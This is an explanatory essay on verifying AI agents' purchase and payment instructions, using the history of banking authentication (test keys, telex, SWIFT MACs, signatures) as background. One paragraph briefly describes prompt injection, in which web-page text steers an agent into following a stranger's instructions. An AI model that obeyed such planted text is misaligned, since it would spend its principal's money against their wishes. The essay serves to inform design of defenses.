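# Verifying instructions that AI agents send on behalf of human principals

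## What must a receiver know before acting on an agent's instruction?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying or paying, for a person or organisation, called the principal. The receiver is the bank, shop or online service that gets the agent's instruction. It usually cannot see what passed between the principal and the agent, so it must decide whether to ship the goods or move the money based on the message, anything attached to it, and what it already knows.

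In the example used throughout, an office manager tells an AI agent to buy ten monitors for at most $2,000 in total, for delivery to the office by Friday. The agent compares some shops and sends an order to one of them. The manager is the principal. (Strictly, the manager is spending the company's money on its behalf, but the two can count as one for now.) There are two receivers, the shop, which must decide whether to ship, and the company's bank, which must decide whether to pay. They see different information, and the bank may see only an amount and a payee.

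Either of them might want proof on six points:

1. Source: who sent this?
2. Integrity: did anyone alter it on the way?
3. Freshness: is it new, or a repeat of an old message?
4. Authority: did the manager give this agent permission to buy?
5. Scope: does this order fall within the limits of that permission?
6. Intent: is it what the manager wants?

Few purchases need all six. A shop selling a $15 cable may accept just a card number. But each can fail while the other five hold or nearly hold, and checking one often doesn't verify another.

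### How the monitor order could go wrong

Anyone can type a company's name into an order form, so a shop that does not check the source may send ten monitors to a stranger and the invoice to the company. With AI agents, the receiver also has to know whether the sender is software. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that it has the permissions the action requires.

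Integrity fails when somebody with access to the connection changes an instruction after the agent sends it. If they change the delivery address on an order for monitors, the monitors go to the wrong place even though the order came from the agent.

Repeated instructions are easy to overlook because an exact copy of a valid message is also valid. If an agent orders ten monitors on Tuesday and someone sends the shop a copy of the order on Wednesday, the office receives twenty monitors and two bills. This is called a replay, and it can also happen by accident, since an agent whose connection drops before the confirmation arrives may order again. Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* classifies repetition and delay under integrity, together with alteration. They should be kept separate here, because a replayed message is unchanged and will pass a test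 for alteration.

Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, describe a remedy in which the check also covers the date and time, so that the receiver can recognize an old message. A copy that arrives within the same minute could still pass. A shop can catch it by keeping a list of order numbers and refusing any number it has already seen. The order should also name the shop, or a second shop without that number on its list could accept a copy.

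Now suppose that the order is from the manager's agent, intact and new, but the manager had only asked the agent to compare prices. Every fact about the message checks out, but the agent had no authority to buy.

Checking whether an order is within the agent's scope is mostly arithmetic. The manager gave the agent permission to spend up to $2,000, and it orders ten monitors at $195 each. The monitors come to $1,950, and $90 for shipping brings the total to $2,040, which is over the limit. A shop could catch this if it knew the limit, but ordinarily it does not. As South and colleagues point out, a user can write restrictions into an agent's prompt, but the service on the other side doesn't learn of them that way. Even a shop that knows the limit can miss a breach. If the agent buys five monitors at $240 from each of two shops, each shop sees an order for only $1,200, while the manager owes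 $2,400. Neither shop can detect that alone, so somebody has to keep a running total across shops.

The remaining question is whether the instruction matches what the principal intended. The agent orders ten monitors for $1,900, to the right address, for delivery on Thursday. The monitors have only VGA inputs, and none of the office's laptops has a VGA port. The order broke no limit, because the manager never thought to mention ports. Most instructions leave gaps like this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes for example that the instruction "Handle my travel" sets no spending ceiling, no list of acceptable airports and no rule on non-refundable tickets.

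### Rules and wishes

Intent differs in kind from the other five. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) distinguish whether an action would follow the rules from whether it would do what the user actually wanted, two questions they think the field conflates under the word "verified". The first has a yes or no answer that anyone can confirm afterwards by looking at the bill. They argue that a receiver can only estimate the answer to the second, because intent has no formal definition to check against and the evidence is in the user's head. Feedback afterwards is a poor substitute, since people judge a decision partly by how it turned out.

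This seems too strong for the VGA monitors. When the manager opens the box, there is little doubt about whether the order matched the instruction. It is more convincing when the manager finds the same monitors $300 cheaper a week later and comes to feel that the order was never what the instruction meant. A receiver cannot tell that complaint from an honest one, and the manager quite possibly can't either.

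One response is to have the user declare the task in advance and test each action against the declaration. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this, treating "is this permitted?" and "is this relevant to the declared task?" as separate questions. The declaration states the objective and lists permitted resources, permitted actions and prohibited resources. The paper also includes a short proof that such a declaration can only narrow what the agent may do. The relevance test would stop an agent with general permission to spend on office supplies from buying chairs when its declared task was to buy monitors. But a declaration is still a set of rules, and if it doesn't mention sockets, the VGA monitors pass. The receiver gets a tighter scope, which somewhat narrows the gap between the rules and what the user wants.

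### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication means checking who sent a message (source) and that nobody altered it (integrity). Diffie and Hellman's account adds protection against repeated messages (freshness). Authorisation concerns what the sender may do (authority and scope). For example, a passport lets a bank teller identify a customer, but it does not entitle that customer to draw on someone else's account.

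The distinction is old, but people who build systems for agents still find it necessary to insist on it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) argue in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that authentication and delegation may both be necessary for authorisation, but that neither is enough to establish that a concrete request is authorised. Authority and scope are therefore separate questions. A shop may have proof that the manager appointed this agent to buy things, but that proof doesn't establish whether the agent may buy these things at this price.

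A valid permission is also not enough if the receiver doesn't check who is presenting it. Suppose the manager writes a valid permission to spend $2,000 on monitors, and the shop honours it for whoever presents it. A thief who copies the permission can then use it to spend the money.

Authorisation therefore depends on authenticating both the order and the grant of permission. The shop needs to know that the order came from the agent and that the limits came from the manager, since limits the agent could write for itself would not constrain it. The shop must also check the integrity and freshness of the grant, as it does for the order. Someone may have changed $2,000 to $20,000, or the grant may be last year's, for a purchase already completed.

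### Shared secrets and signatures

Authentication relies mainly on two tools. The simpler one is the message authentication code, or MAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver. The sender transmits the message and the code together. The receiver runs the same computation on the message as it arrived and accepts it only if the two codes match. If someone changes ten monitors to a hundred in transit, the codes will differ, and an outsider without the key cannot work out the right new one. If the message includes a date and an order number, the receiver can also detect replays.

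A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a matching public key that the signer gives out. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US standards agency NIST issues for federal use, the signer typically condenses the message into a short digest and computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The verifier makes a digest of the message in the same way and uses the public key to test the signature against it. Anyone with the public key can therefore check that a signature was made by someone with the private key.

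With a MAC, by contrast, anyone who can check a code can also make one. This does no harm while the parties trust each other, but it means that a MAC cannot settle a dispute over which of them wrote a message. Suppose the company and the shop share a key, and the shop delivers a hundred monitors with a bill for $19,500. The company says it ordered ten. The shop produces an order for a hundred with a correct MAC, and an arbitrator who is given the key confirms that the code is correct. The shop could have written the order itself, since it also had the key, or the agent may have ordered a hundred and the company may be lying about it. The evidence would be the same in both cases.

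Diffie and Hellman call this the threat of dispute. In their example, a dishonest stockbroker might forge orders from clients to cover unauthorised trading, or a client might disown a genuine order after seeing that it will lose money. They reason that such a case calls for a message that anyone can check and that nobody but the sender, not "even the recipient", could have produced.

A signature can meet that requirement. The shop holds only the company's public key and cannot sign with it. If the order for a hundred monitors checks out against that key, the arbitrator can conclude that the shop didn't forge it and that somebody with the private key signed it. This is much stronger evidence than a MAC would provide, but it doesn't prove that the company meant to buy a hundred monitors. To attribute the order to the company, the arbitrator also needs a trustworthy way of knowing that the public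 key is the company's, and the private key must have stayed private. NIST says the security of the whole arrangement depends on that secrecy. A company that regrets an order can always claim that a thief took its key, and the signature alone can't disprove the claim.

Nor does a signature stop replays on its own, since whoever copies a signed order copies the signature along with it.

When an AI agent signs an order, it also matters whose private key it uses. If the agent's own software holds the key, a valid signature on the order for a hundred monitors shows that the agent's key signed it, but not that the manager allowed it. If the manager had separately signed a limit of ten, the arbitrator could compare that limit with the order without relying on the manager's later account. Designers of agent payments call such a signed record of limits a mandate.

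Signatures are also more practical than MACs because they don't require a separate shared secret for every pair of parties. Diffie and Hellman give the number of pairs among *n* parties as (*n*² − *n*)/2, so a thousand buyers and shops using MACs would need 499,500 keys, each delivered in secret beforehand. An agent shares no key with a shop it has never dealt with, but it could present a signature straight away, provided the shop had some way to find out whose public key it was using to check the signature.

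### A clerk, a bank terminal and an AI agent

The six points also apply when the sender is not an AI, but how much a receiver can safely infer from one point about the others depends on the sender.

If the manager sends a clerk to buy the monitors, the shop is dealing with one person, who can only be in one shop at a time and who answers to an employer and, ultimately, a court. The clerk may well notice the VGA sockets and ring the office. A bank terminal, at the opposite extreme, exercises no judgement and transmits whatever the operator types, in the same way every time. So once the bank knows that the terminal is genuine and who is using it, it has little more to learn about where the instruction came from.

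An AI agent is software, like the terminal, but it composes the order itself, like the clerk. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, says that a human approves each transaction in ordinary payments, whereas agents can decide whether, when and how to transact. No person made the choices that turned the manager's sentence into the shop's order. A stranger may have influenced some of them, because text on a web page the agent reads can steer it into following someone else's instructions, an attack called prompt injection.

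Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, list the properties that make an AI agent hard to identify. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Anyone with the model's files can run many copies, which are cryptographically indistinguishable. The agent has no legal standing, so a person or an organisation has to be responsible for it. They conclude that authentication establishes who is communicating but not what that party is about to do. This is also true of human clerks, but a shop that misjudges a clerk has somebody to pursue and makes the mistake only once, while a shop that misjudges an agent may be dealing with a thousand copies of it.

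A receiver first needs to know whether it is dealing with a person or an agent, and services often can't tell. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by two of the agency's identity specialists, warns that businesses may struggle to distinguish a consumer's agent from the consumer, especially when the consumer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* attributes the general difficulty to checks designed for direct human interaction, and lists the lack of a consistent way to verify what a user intended as one of the gaps.

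Official guidance is at an early stage. In February 2026, the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and convey the intent of that action, and how to tie what the agent does back to a human's authorisation. The proposed project would begin with agents inside an organisation, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It left external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later phase, and to the shop in the example, the office manager's agent is one of these.

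## How did banks check payment orders sent by telegraph and telex?

Banks began paying out money on telegraphed instructions in the nineteenth century. A bank in California might wire a bank in London and ask it to pay £1,000 to a named person from the California bank's account there. Anderson explains in *Security Engineering* that human operators relayed these messages, and any of them could read a payment order, alter it, or forge one.

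In January 1875 a young man who went by the name of Crowell forged a telegraphed payment order in Colusa, California. He worked for the local Western Union agent, who let him send telegrams when the agent was out. Crowell wired the Bank of California in San Francisco in the name of the Colusa bank's cashier: "Pay Chas. H. Crowley twelve hundred dollars, gold." He then travelled to San Francisco, found an acquaintance to vouch for him, collected the money and disappeared. In *Bank of Cal. v. W. Union Tel. Co*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1877, the bank's lawyers argued that he had learned how the two banks worded their telegrams through his access to the office. He needed little else to forge the order, since it contained nothing that only the Colusa bank could have known.

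A later cashier was more careful but still paid a forged order. In the Ninth Circuit case *Pacific Postal Tel. Cable Co. v. Bank of Palo Alto* (1901), a telegraph operator named Minkler had forged the order for an accomplice to collect. Before paying, the cashier asked the telegraph operator in Palo Alto whether the telegram was all right, and the operator said it was. But the Palo Alto operator worked for the same company as Minkler and could know only that the telegram had arrived over the company's wires.

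Many banks and express companies put their telegrams into code, which shortened them and hid their contents. Wells Fargo sent its first money orders by telegraph in 1864 without a cipher, but required one for all of them by the 1870s, according to its company history *Secret codes that kept transactions safe*. Codes made telegrams harder for a snooping clerk to read, but did not stop alteration. In Anderson's example, "mauve" stands for 1,000 and "magenta" for 1,000,000. A clerk who compares coded telegrams with payments he knows about can work out what the words mean and swap one for the other. Telegrams coded with the Federal Reserve's 1921 codebook still needed a separate test for genuineness, according to Bellovin's *Financial Cryptography in the Telegraph Era*.

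### Test words

At first, that test was a secret word that the sender added to the telegram. In *Frank Miller*, Bellovin writes that the oldest telegraphic example he could find is in a codebook that Slater published in 1876. Slater complained that a surprising number of people acted on any telegram that seemed to come from a correspondent they knew.

Frank Miller, a banker in Sacramento, published a neater scheme in 1882. His codebook had a list of 100 test words. Each bank also wrote out a list of irregular numbers, such as Miller's examples 483, 281, 175 and 892, and sent the other a copy. To send an order, the banker took the next unused number on the list, say 483, and used its last two digits to pick test word 83, which he added to the telegram. The receiver looked up the word in the same way from its copy of the list and checked that it matched. Both banks then crossed off 483. If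 someone sent the telegram again the next day, it would fail the check because the receiver would now expect word 81, from 281.

The weakness was that the test word depended only on the list, not on the message. An operator could receive an order to pay $500 to Smith and pass on an order to pay $5,000 to Jones with the same test word. The receiver would find the word it expected and pay Jones. In *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension*, Bellovin describes the test words as "not really linked to the message itself". He thinks that Miller overlooked this. Six years before Miller, Slater had warned that a servant carrying a telegram to the office could substitute one of his own, with his master's test already on it. Slater's book offered variants that protected the date and the number of words. These would have caught a substitution that changed either, but replacing Smith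 with Jones leaves the number of words the same.

Miller's scheme also assumed that telegrams arrived in the order the sender wrote them. If an urgent telegram overtook one sent at the cheaper night rate, both genuine telegrams would fail the test. Mainly for this reason, Bellovin doubts that anyone used Miller's cipher, which drew on the same list of numbers.

### Test keys

Banks computed a number, called the test key, from the details of each order, which tied the key to that order. Two banks agreed in advance which details to use, called the test elements, and shared secret tables that assigned a number to each. To compute the key, the sender looked up the numbers and added them, then put the total in the telegram. The receiver did the same with the details in the telegram that arrived and compared the totals.

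Here is a small example with invented tables. A New York bank sends a London bank its order number 12, for $47,000, on the 8th of the month. The banks share this table for amounts:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | 12 | 59 | 33 | 81 | 67 | 04 | 48 | 90 | 26 | 75 |
| Thousands | 31 | 08 | 77 | 32 | 19 | 64 | 85 | 40 | 23 | 96 |

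They have also agreed that dollars count as 18, New York to London as 29 and the 8th of the month as 46, and that they add the order number as it stands. For $47,000 the New York clerk takes 67 for the 4 and 40 for the 7. The test key is

67 + 40 + 18 + 29 + 46 + 12 = 212.

If an operator changes $47,000 to $97,000, the London clerk finds 75 in the tables instead of 67 and gets a key of 220. The telegram has 212, so London does not pay, and the operator cannot work out the right key without the tables. Sending the telegram again does not help either, because London has already paid order 12, and changing the number to 13 would change the key.

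Some alterations go undetected. This table ignores everything below a thousand dollars, so $47,999 has the same key as $47,000. $93,000 also has the same key, because 75 + 32 equals 67 + 40. The sum doesn't include the payee, so an operator could write in an accomplice's name without changing the 212. Anderson notes that most real systems were more complex, with tables for currencies, dates and even the recipient's account number.

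Someone who collected enough telegrams could also reconstruct the tables. Suppose order 13, sent the same day, is for $97,000 and has the key 221, which is 9 more than the key of order 12. If the clerk guesses that the order number accounts for 1, the other 8 must be the difference between the first-row entries for 9 and 4. From then on, the clerk can change a 4 in that position to a 9 and add 8 to the key, without knowing any of the numbers in the table. Anderson estimates that a patient analyst would need between a few dozen and a few hundred tested messages, depending on the design, to forge a transaction.

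The better systems used four-digit numbers and shortened the result, so that each telegram revealed less about the tables. In Anderson's example, a total of 7549 becomes 23 because the clerk adds 7 and 5, then 4 and 9, and keeps only the last digit of each sum. Shortening the result also means that many more orders share the same key.

The real trouble was that banks used the same tables again and again. Simple arithmetic is enough if the key is new each time. Anderson gives the modern version, in which the order is written as a number *M* and the two sides share two secret numbers, *k*₁ and *k*₂, and a large prime *p*. The code is

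*A* = *k*₁*M* + *k*₂ (mod *p*),

that is, the remainder after division by *p*. An attacker who sees one order and its code still has *p* possible pairs of secret numbers to choose from. For any different order smaller than *p*, each pair gives a different code, so every code is equally likely and the attacker can only guess. This holds however much computing power the attacker has, provided that nobody uses the pair twice.

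Test keys were weak, but they seem to have served banks well from the late nineteenth century through the 1980s. In several years as a bank security consultant, Anderson heard of only two frauds that exploited them. In one, an outsider worked out how to forge a key but failed because he did not understand the bank's procedures. In the other, a dishonest employee stole a small sum. Anderson acknowledges that this evidence comes from lunchtime talk among elderly auditors, and banks had reasons to keep their losses quiet. But if such fraud had been common, the auditors would probably have known of more cases.

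### Friedman's machine

William Friedman, the US Army's leading cryptographer, proposed replacing the tables with a machine. He described his "Authenticating Device for Banks" in June 1944 but had not tried it by then (NSA, *Patent Record*, 1944).

The machine had a row of rotors on a shaft. Each was a wheel with ten electrical contacts on either side and scrambled wiring between them. Every day the banks put the rotors in a new secret order. To test a telegram, the clerk turned two rotors to its serial number, one to its currency and the next six to its amount, then moved a lever through three positions. At each position, current ran through the rotors and lit one of ten numbered lamps. If the lamps lit were 7, 5 and 9, the clerk looked up 759 in the codebook and sent it as ROXIP. For a transfer in the other direction, the clerk used three different lever positions and got a different number.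 The receiving bank set up its own machine from the telegram and checked that it produced the same number.

Only 720 three-digit test groups were possible (10 × 9 × 8), because no digit could appear twice. The lever sent current in at a different contact each time, and the wiring never led two contacts to the same lamp. Friedman compared this with 10 million possible amounts. (His six rotors stop at $999,999, but the amount in his drawing, $9,756,125, has seven digits.) On average, about 13,900 amounts shared each test group, and a forger who guessed blindly had a 1 in 720 chance of success.

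Friedman gave this sharing of test groups one sentence, in which he considered it unavoidable and common to all systems of this kind, and thought it did no serious damage. Some sharing is unavoidable whenever there are fewer test groups than orders, but the designers could have reduced it by using five lamps instead of three. That would have given 30,240 groups, though clerks would have had to handle a longer test.

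He gave no argument for the claim that it did little damage, but there is a simple one. The forger doesn't know which 13,900 amounts match, and a wrong guess gives the bank a forged telegram to investigate. A single attempt to steal $1 million would have a 719 in 720 chance of failure and bring in about $1,400 on average, which would deter most thieves. The same odds would be a poor defence for a computer system that lets an attacker try thousands of times an hour, which is one reason modern codes are much longer. A guess at the 128-bit code that Anderson describes has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right.

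### Telex and the cost of checking

Telex was a network of teleprinters whose users dialled each other directly, so no clerk had to relay the message. The machines exchanged identifying codes, called answerbacks, at the start and end of a call. An answerback was evidence of which machine was on the line but not of who was typing, so banks went on using test keys.

Scott and Zachariadis (2012), in *Origins and Development of SWIFT, 1973–2009*, interviewed a former installations engineer at SWIFT, the messaging network that banks set up to replace telex. The engineer recalled that the sender worked out a key by hand for every telex, using two sets of tables "like logarithmic tables". If both banks were small, a clerk at the receiving bank repeated the calculation by hand. Some banks sent hundreds or even thousands of these messages a day. The engineer called the process "incredibly labour intensive"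 and "incredibly prone to human error".

No measured error rates support this account, and the engineer worked for the company that sold the alternative. But the workload is plausible. If a calculation took three minutes, a bank that sent 1,000 tested telexes a day would need 50 hours of clerks' time to produce the keys, and its correspondents would need another 50 to check them. Every arithmetic error also made a genuine order look forged, and someone then had to find out whether it was. Scott and Zachariadis add that a cross-border transaction often took more than ten telexes, all in free text that a person had to read and interpret.

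Banks eventually used software to calculate test keys. IBM's *MERVA for ESA User's Guide* (2001), a manual for a program that banks used to handle their messages, shows that test keys were still in use well after the 1980s. A clerk typed the currency, amount and date into a form, with up to four letters from the beneficiary's name if the method required them. The program added secret numbers and message sequence numbers that it never displayed, and returned a key. In the manual's example, a London bank asks a Manchester bank to pay $5,000 into the account of H. J. Janssen, and the key is 50301. The space for letters is blank, so as far as the example shows, someone could have replaced Janssen's name and account number with their own and the key would still have been correct.

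### An honest order, garbled

Operators also changed messages by accident. In June 1887 Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, telegraphed William Toland, his buyer in Kansas, to report a purchase. The message was partly in a private code, in which "bay" meant "I have bought" and "quo" meant 500,000 pounds. Between two telegraph offices in Kansas, "bay" became "buy", a difference of one dot in Morse code, and Toland read an instruction to buy 500,000 pounds of wool. He bought about 300,000 pounds before he stopped, and Primrose lost more than $20,000 settling with the sellers.

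Primrose sued, but in *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph* (1894), the U.S. Supreme Court held him to the terms on the back of the telegraph form. For an extra half of the normal fee, Western Union would have telegraphed the message back to Philadelphia for comparison. If the sender did not order this repeat, the company owed no more than the fee for any mistake. Primrose had paid $1.15 and had not ordered a repeat, which would have cost about 58 cents more, so he could recover at most $1.15. The form also offered insurance, at 2 per cent of the agreed risk for distances over 1,000 miles, or $400 to cover $20,000.

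Primrose's telegram was a trading message without a test key. A key of the usual kind, a sum over the quantity, the date and a serial number, might well have missed the error. The number in the message, "quo", arrived intact, so the sum would have come out right. It would not have covered the word whose alteration turned a report into an order. A check on every word would have caught the change, and such checks existed. Bellovin's *Frank Miller* mentions an 1881 scheme for sending astronomical data in which one word checked the whole telegram.

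Later codebooks included check digits for numbers, again to catch mistakes. The digits followed published rules, so a dishonest operator with the book could change a number and then correct its check digit. Detecting forgery requires a secret, which the banks' shared tables provided.

### What a test key proved

A test key covered the first three of the six points that a receiver might want proof of, but left a gap in each. A correct key was good evidence of the source because someone with the two banks' tables had probably computed it, but it did not identify that person. The receiving bank had the same tables and could have computed the key itself, so a test key, like a MAC, could not settle a dispute between the banks.

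The key protected only the details included in its sum, and an altered order could still match by chance. To tell whether an order was new, the receiver had to keep track of serial numbers and dates. IBM's program did this by flagging any telex whose key was correct but whose sequence number skipped ahead or filled an earlier gap. A skipped number could mean that a telex was late or that someone had intercepted it.

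The key gave no evidence of authority or scope. In the invented example, the London bank could not tell from the key, 212, whether a customer in New York had asked for the payment, or whether the clerk who calculated the key had permission to send $47,000. Banks relied on their own office procedures to check these things. IBM's program could require staff to enter, verify and authorise a message in separate steps before sending it, but each bank chose its own steps and could give one employee permission for all of them, and the receiving bank saw only the resulting message. An employee with the tables could therefore produce a correct key for an order that no customer had given, and an outsider who learned a bank's secret code could do much the same, as Stanley Rifkin did in 1978.

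The key was even less useful for checking what the customer intended. If the New York customer had named the wrong payee, or had meant to send $4,700 instead of the amount in the order, the clerk would still have computed the key correctly and the London bank would have paid.

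## What did SWIFT change in how banks verify each other's instructions?

When banks wrote payment orders in free text, a person had to find the amount and the payee before anyone could compute a test key from them. SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, gave each detail a fixed place in the message so that a computer could find it. Banks could then replace the clerk's test key with a computer-generated message authentication code (MAC), which is much harder to forge.

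### Citibank's format and the banks' own

By the late 1960s, several large banks wanted a private network for international payments, and some were building their own. Sixty-eight banks from the United States and Europe paid for a joint study. The study led 239 banks from 15 countries to found SWIFT on 3 May 1973, according to Scott and Zachariadis in *The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT)*. SWIFT was a member-owned cooperative with headquarters in Brussels, which avoided a choice between New York and London.

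In the same year, a subsidiary of First National City Bank of New York, later renamed Citibank, developed a rival format called MARTI (Machine Readable Telegraphic Input). The bank gave its correspondents, the banks with which it exchanged payments, until 31 March 1975 to adopt it. Renato Polo, an Italian banker, recalled that Citibank threatened to return any telex in another format and any instructions sent by mail.

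The other banks objected mainly that rebuilding their procedures around MARTI would make them dependent on one correspondent, and that the next big bank could demand a different format. SWIFT's format required everyone to change their procedures, but only once. A former Citigroup vice president told Scott and Zachariadis that MARTI's aim had been correct, but that the benefit would come only if the biggest banks made the change together.

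Scott and Zachariadis credit the ultimatum with driving banks into SWIFT, but their own figures suggest a smaller effect. SWIFT had 239 member banks in 1973 and only 270 by the end of 1975. The ultimatum may have done more to keep existing members committed until the network carried its first message on 9 May 1977. Citibank closed MARTI that year.

SWIFT carries messages between banks and does not hold or move their money, but a great deal of money came to depend on those messages. Congress's audit office, GAO (1989), reported that SWIFT handled about a million messages a day in 1987. Officials estimated that these messages started some 80 per cent of the transfers through CHIPS, the main US system for international dollar payments.

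### What a computer could check

SWIFT gave each kind of message a number. A payment for a customer was an MT 100, short for message type 100. In an example that Scott and Zachariadis reproduce, a French importer pays an Italian supplier. These are some of its fields:

| Field | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1234567890 | Sender's reference number |
| 32A | 010605GBP45000, | 5 June 2001, pounds sterling, 45,000 |
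| 50 | MASTERS IMPORT, Cambrai | Customer who is paying |
| 59 | GRAND IMPORT, Pescara, with an account number | Beneficiary |
| 70 | INV 5591 | Invoice to be paid |

A computer can read the amount in this message from field 32A. It can reject an order that has no beneficiary, a date of 31 June or a currency that doesn't exist. The receiving bank's computer can also look up the account in the bank's books and check whether reference 1234567890 has arrived before.

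Numbered message types might also have prevented the loss suffered by Frank Primrose, the wool dealer who lost $20,000 when "bay" became "buy". SWIFT gives customer payments and account statements different numbers and fields, so one wrong letter is unlikely to turn a report into an order. Jamie Shay, a banker who later ran SWIFT's standards department, remembered that the field names made the first messages much clearer than telexes, which staff sometimes misinterpreted.

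But a false order can be well formed. If someone changes £45,000 to £95,000, field 32A still contains a date, a currency and a number.

### How a bank MAC works

Jacques Cerveau, who led SWIFT's first operations team, said that telex test keys "were not something that could be used" on the new network. The team wrote its own algorithm, which computed a code from selected message fields so that changing a single character of the amount or the beneficiary's name would be detectable.

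Standards bodies later published methods that any bank could use. The American standard was ANSI X9.9, and its international counterpart was ISO 8730 (*Banking*, 1990). ISO 8730 requires the MAC to cover a message number and the date the sender computes the MAC. It must also cover the amount, the currency, the value date (when the money becomes available), the beneficiary and the parties to credit and debit, whenever these appear in the message. A bank using the standard could therefore no longer leave out the payee, as some test keys did. Anything outside the MAC can still be changed without detection, unless the two banks choose to cover the whole text.

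The original method scrambles the message piece by piece and carries each result into the next step. Here is a toy version that works on single digits. The two banks share this secret table:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes | 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The message is 473, in which 47 is the amount in thousands and 3 stands for the payee. The sender looks up 4 and gets 9, then adds the next digit, 7, to get 16. The sender keeps the 6 and looks it up, which gives 7. Adding the last digit, 3, makes 10, and looking up the 0 gives the code, 3.

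If a forger changes 47 to 97, the correct code increases by 5, to 8. With a test key, this change would add the same number in every order, but here the effect of changing an early digit depends on the digits after it. When the payee is 6 instead of 3, changing 47 to 97 takes the code from 0 to 9.

The real method works on pieces of 64 bits, enough for eight characters. A table for pieces of that size would need about 18 billion billion entries, so the banks use a cipher, originally DES, to compute each entry from a secret key. They keep half of the final result and write it as eight characters, each a digit or a letter from A to F, as in ISO's example, 5A6F 09C3.

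An attacker with enough telegrams could reconstruct a test key's tables. ISO judges a message authentication code (MAC) algorithm on the assumption that the attacker has any number of messages, along with their codes made with the same key. Even then, the attacker should have no better method than searching for the key or guessing the code.

There are 16⁸ possible codes, or about 4.3 billion, compared with 720 for Friedman's machine. A thief guessing the code for a $1 million order would gain an average of about $1,400 per attempt against the machine, but only about a fortieth of a cent against the bank MAC. This still assumes that the receiver notices failures, because a computer that could submit 1,000 different codes a second for the same order would find the right one in about 25 days on average.

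Computers also took over the clerks' arithmetic. A slide from a University of Edinburgh course illustrates a test key by adding 71, 29, 54 and 53 to get 208. The correct sum is 207, and errors like this made genuine orders look forged.

MACs could also produce false alarms, because a harmless change alters the code as much as a fraudulent one. If a telex network turned small letters into capitals or moved a line break, the order would fail the check. ISO therefore included an option in which both banks convert the text to capitals, replace line breaks with spaces and delete unusual characters before computing the MAC.

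ISO also ruled out using the same message number twice with the same date and key, so that the receiver can recognise a repeat.

### The Treasury's order of 1986

On 2 October 1986, US Treasury Secretary James Baker made authentication compulsory for the federal government's electronic transfers. *Treasury Order 106-09* (1986) required measures that conformed to X9.9 or an equivalent technique. It applied to federal systems that sent, relayed, received or processed the government's own transfers, so it did not oblige two private banks to use a MAC with each other. *Treasury Directive 16-02* (1992) restated the policy.

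The Federal Reserve was slow to add message authentication to Fedwire, the larger system it ran for banks, which carried 66 million transfers worth $253 trillion in 1988. An outside review had recommended authentication for Fedwire in 1983. More than six years later, GAO (1990) found it in use between the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, while the Federal Reserve was still testing prototypes at four of its banks. GAO knew of no reported fraud by the people who operated or oversaw Fedwire, CHIPS or SWIFT. That may explain the delay, although GAO's statement did not cover fraud by employees of the banks that used these systems.

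### Fraud at either end

A MAC protects a message between the two banks. ISO 16609, *Financial services — Requirements for message authentication using symmetric techniques* (2012), warns that following the standard gives no protection against "internal fraud perpetrated by the sender or the receiver", or against a receiver who forges a MAC. The 1990 standard had much the same warning.

SWIFT kept records to guard against forgery by the receiver. The Edinburgh slides summarise its design as MACs for integrity and logs for non-repudiation, which means preventing a sender from falsely denying that it sent a message. If a London bank invented an order from New York, SWIFT's log would contain no record of it. The banks therefore had to trust SWIFT's records, and GAO had found that the same people at SWIFT designed security features and audited them. SWIFT replied that regular reviews by outsiders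 made up for this.

The log does not help against an employee at the New York bank who enters a false payment, because it would only show that the order came from New York.

### From shared keys to signatures

SWIFT members originally exchanged secret keys on paper, one pair of banks at a time, and later through a system called Bilateral Key Exchange. The 2,537 institutions on the network in 1988 could have formed 3.2 million pairs, although each needed keys only for those it dealt with.

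In the 2000s SWIFT began to replace the bilateral keys with digital signatures. Finextra's *ING Belgium first to pilot PKI security for SwiftNet FIN* reported the first signed payment message on the network, which ING Belgium sent in a 2006 trial. The general move began in 2007, and SWIFT retired the old keys in 2009.

PKI, or public-key infrastructure, lets a receiver find out whose public key it is using. A certification authority issues each user a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that user. SWIFT runs the authority for its own network and had issued nearly 2 million certificates in 20 years, according to SWIFT (2019). Banks keep their private keys in hardware security modules, devices built to resist tampering.

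Signatures prevent the receiver from forging instructions, which is one of the weaknesses that ISO describes. The dishonest employee in New York can still send a payment, and it now carries the bank's valid signature.

### Who may send what

The shared keys had also let a bank block unwanted senders by refusing to exchange keys with them. Without that exchange, a sender could not send the bank an authenticated order. Signatures removed this control, because any member can check any other member's signature. SWIFT therefore introduced the Relationship Management Application (RMA) as a separate way for a bank to choose its correspondents.

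Under RMA, a bank needs the receiver's permission to send it messages. If a London bank is willing to take messages from a New York bank, it issues an authorisation, and the New York bank can start sending once it accepts. For messages in the other direction, the New York bank has to issue its own authorisation. Either bank can later revoke the one it issued. *A spotlight on RMA Analysis* (Vergel de Dios, 2018) describes the exchange as mandatory for FIN, the SWIFT service that carries payment orders.

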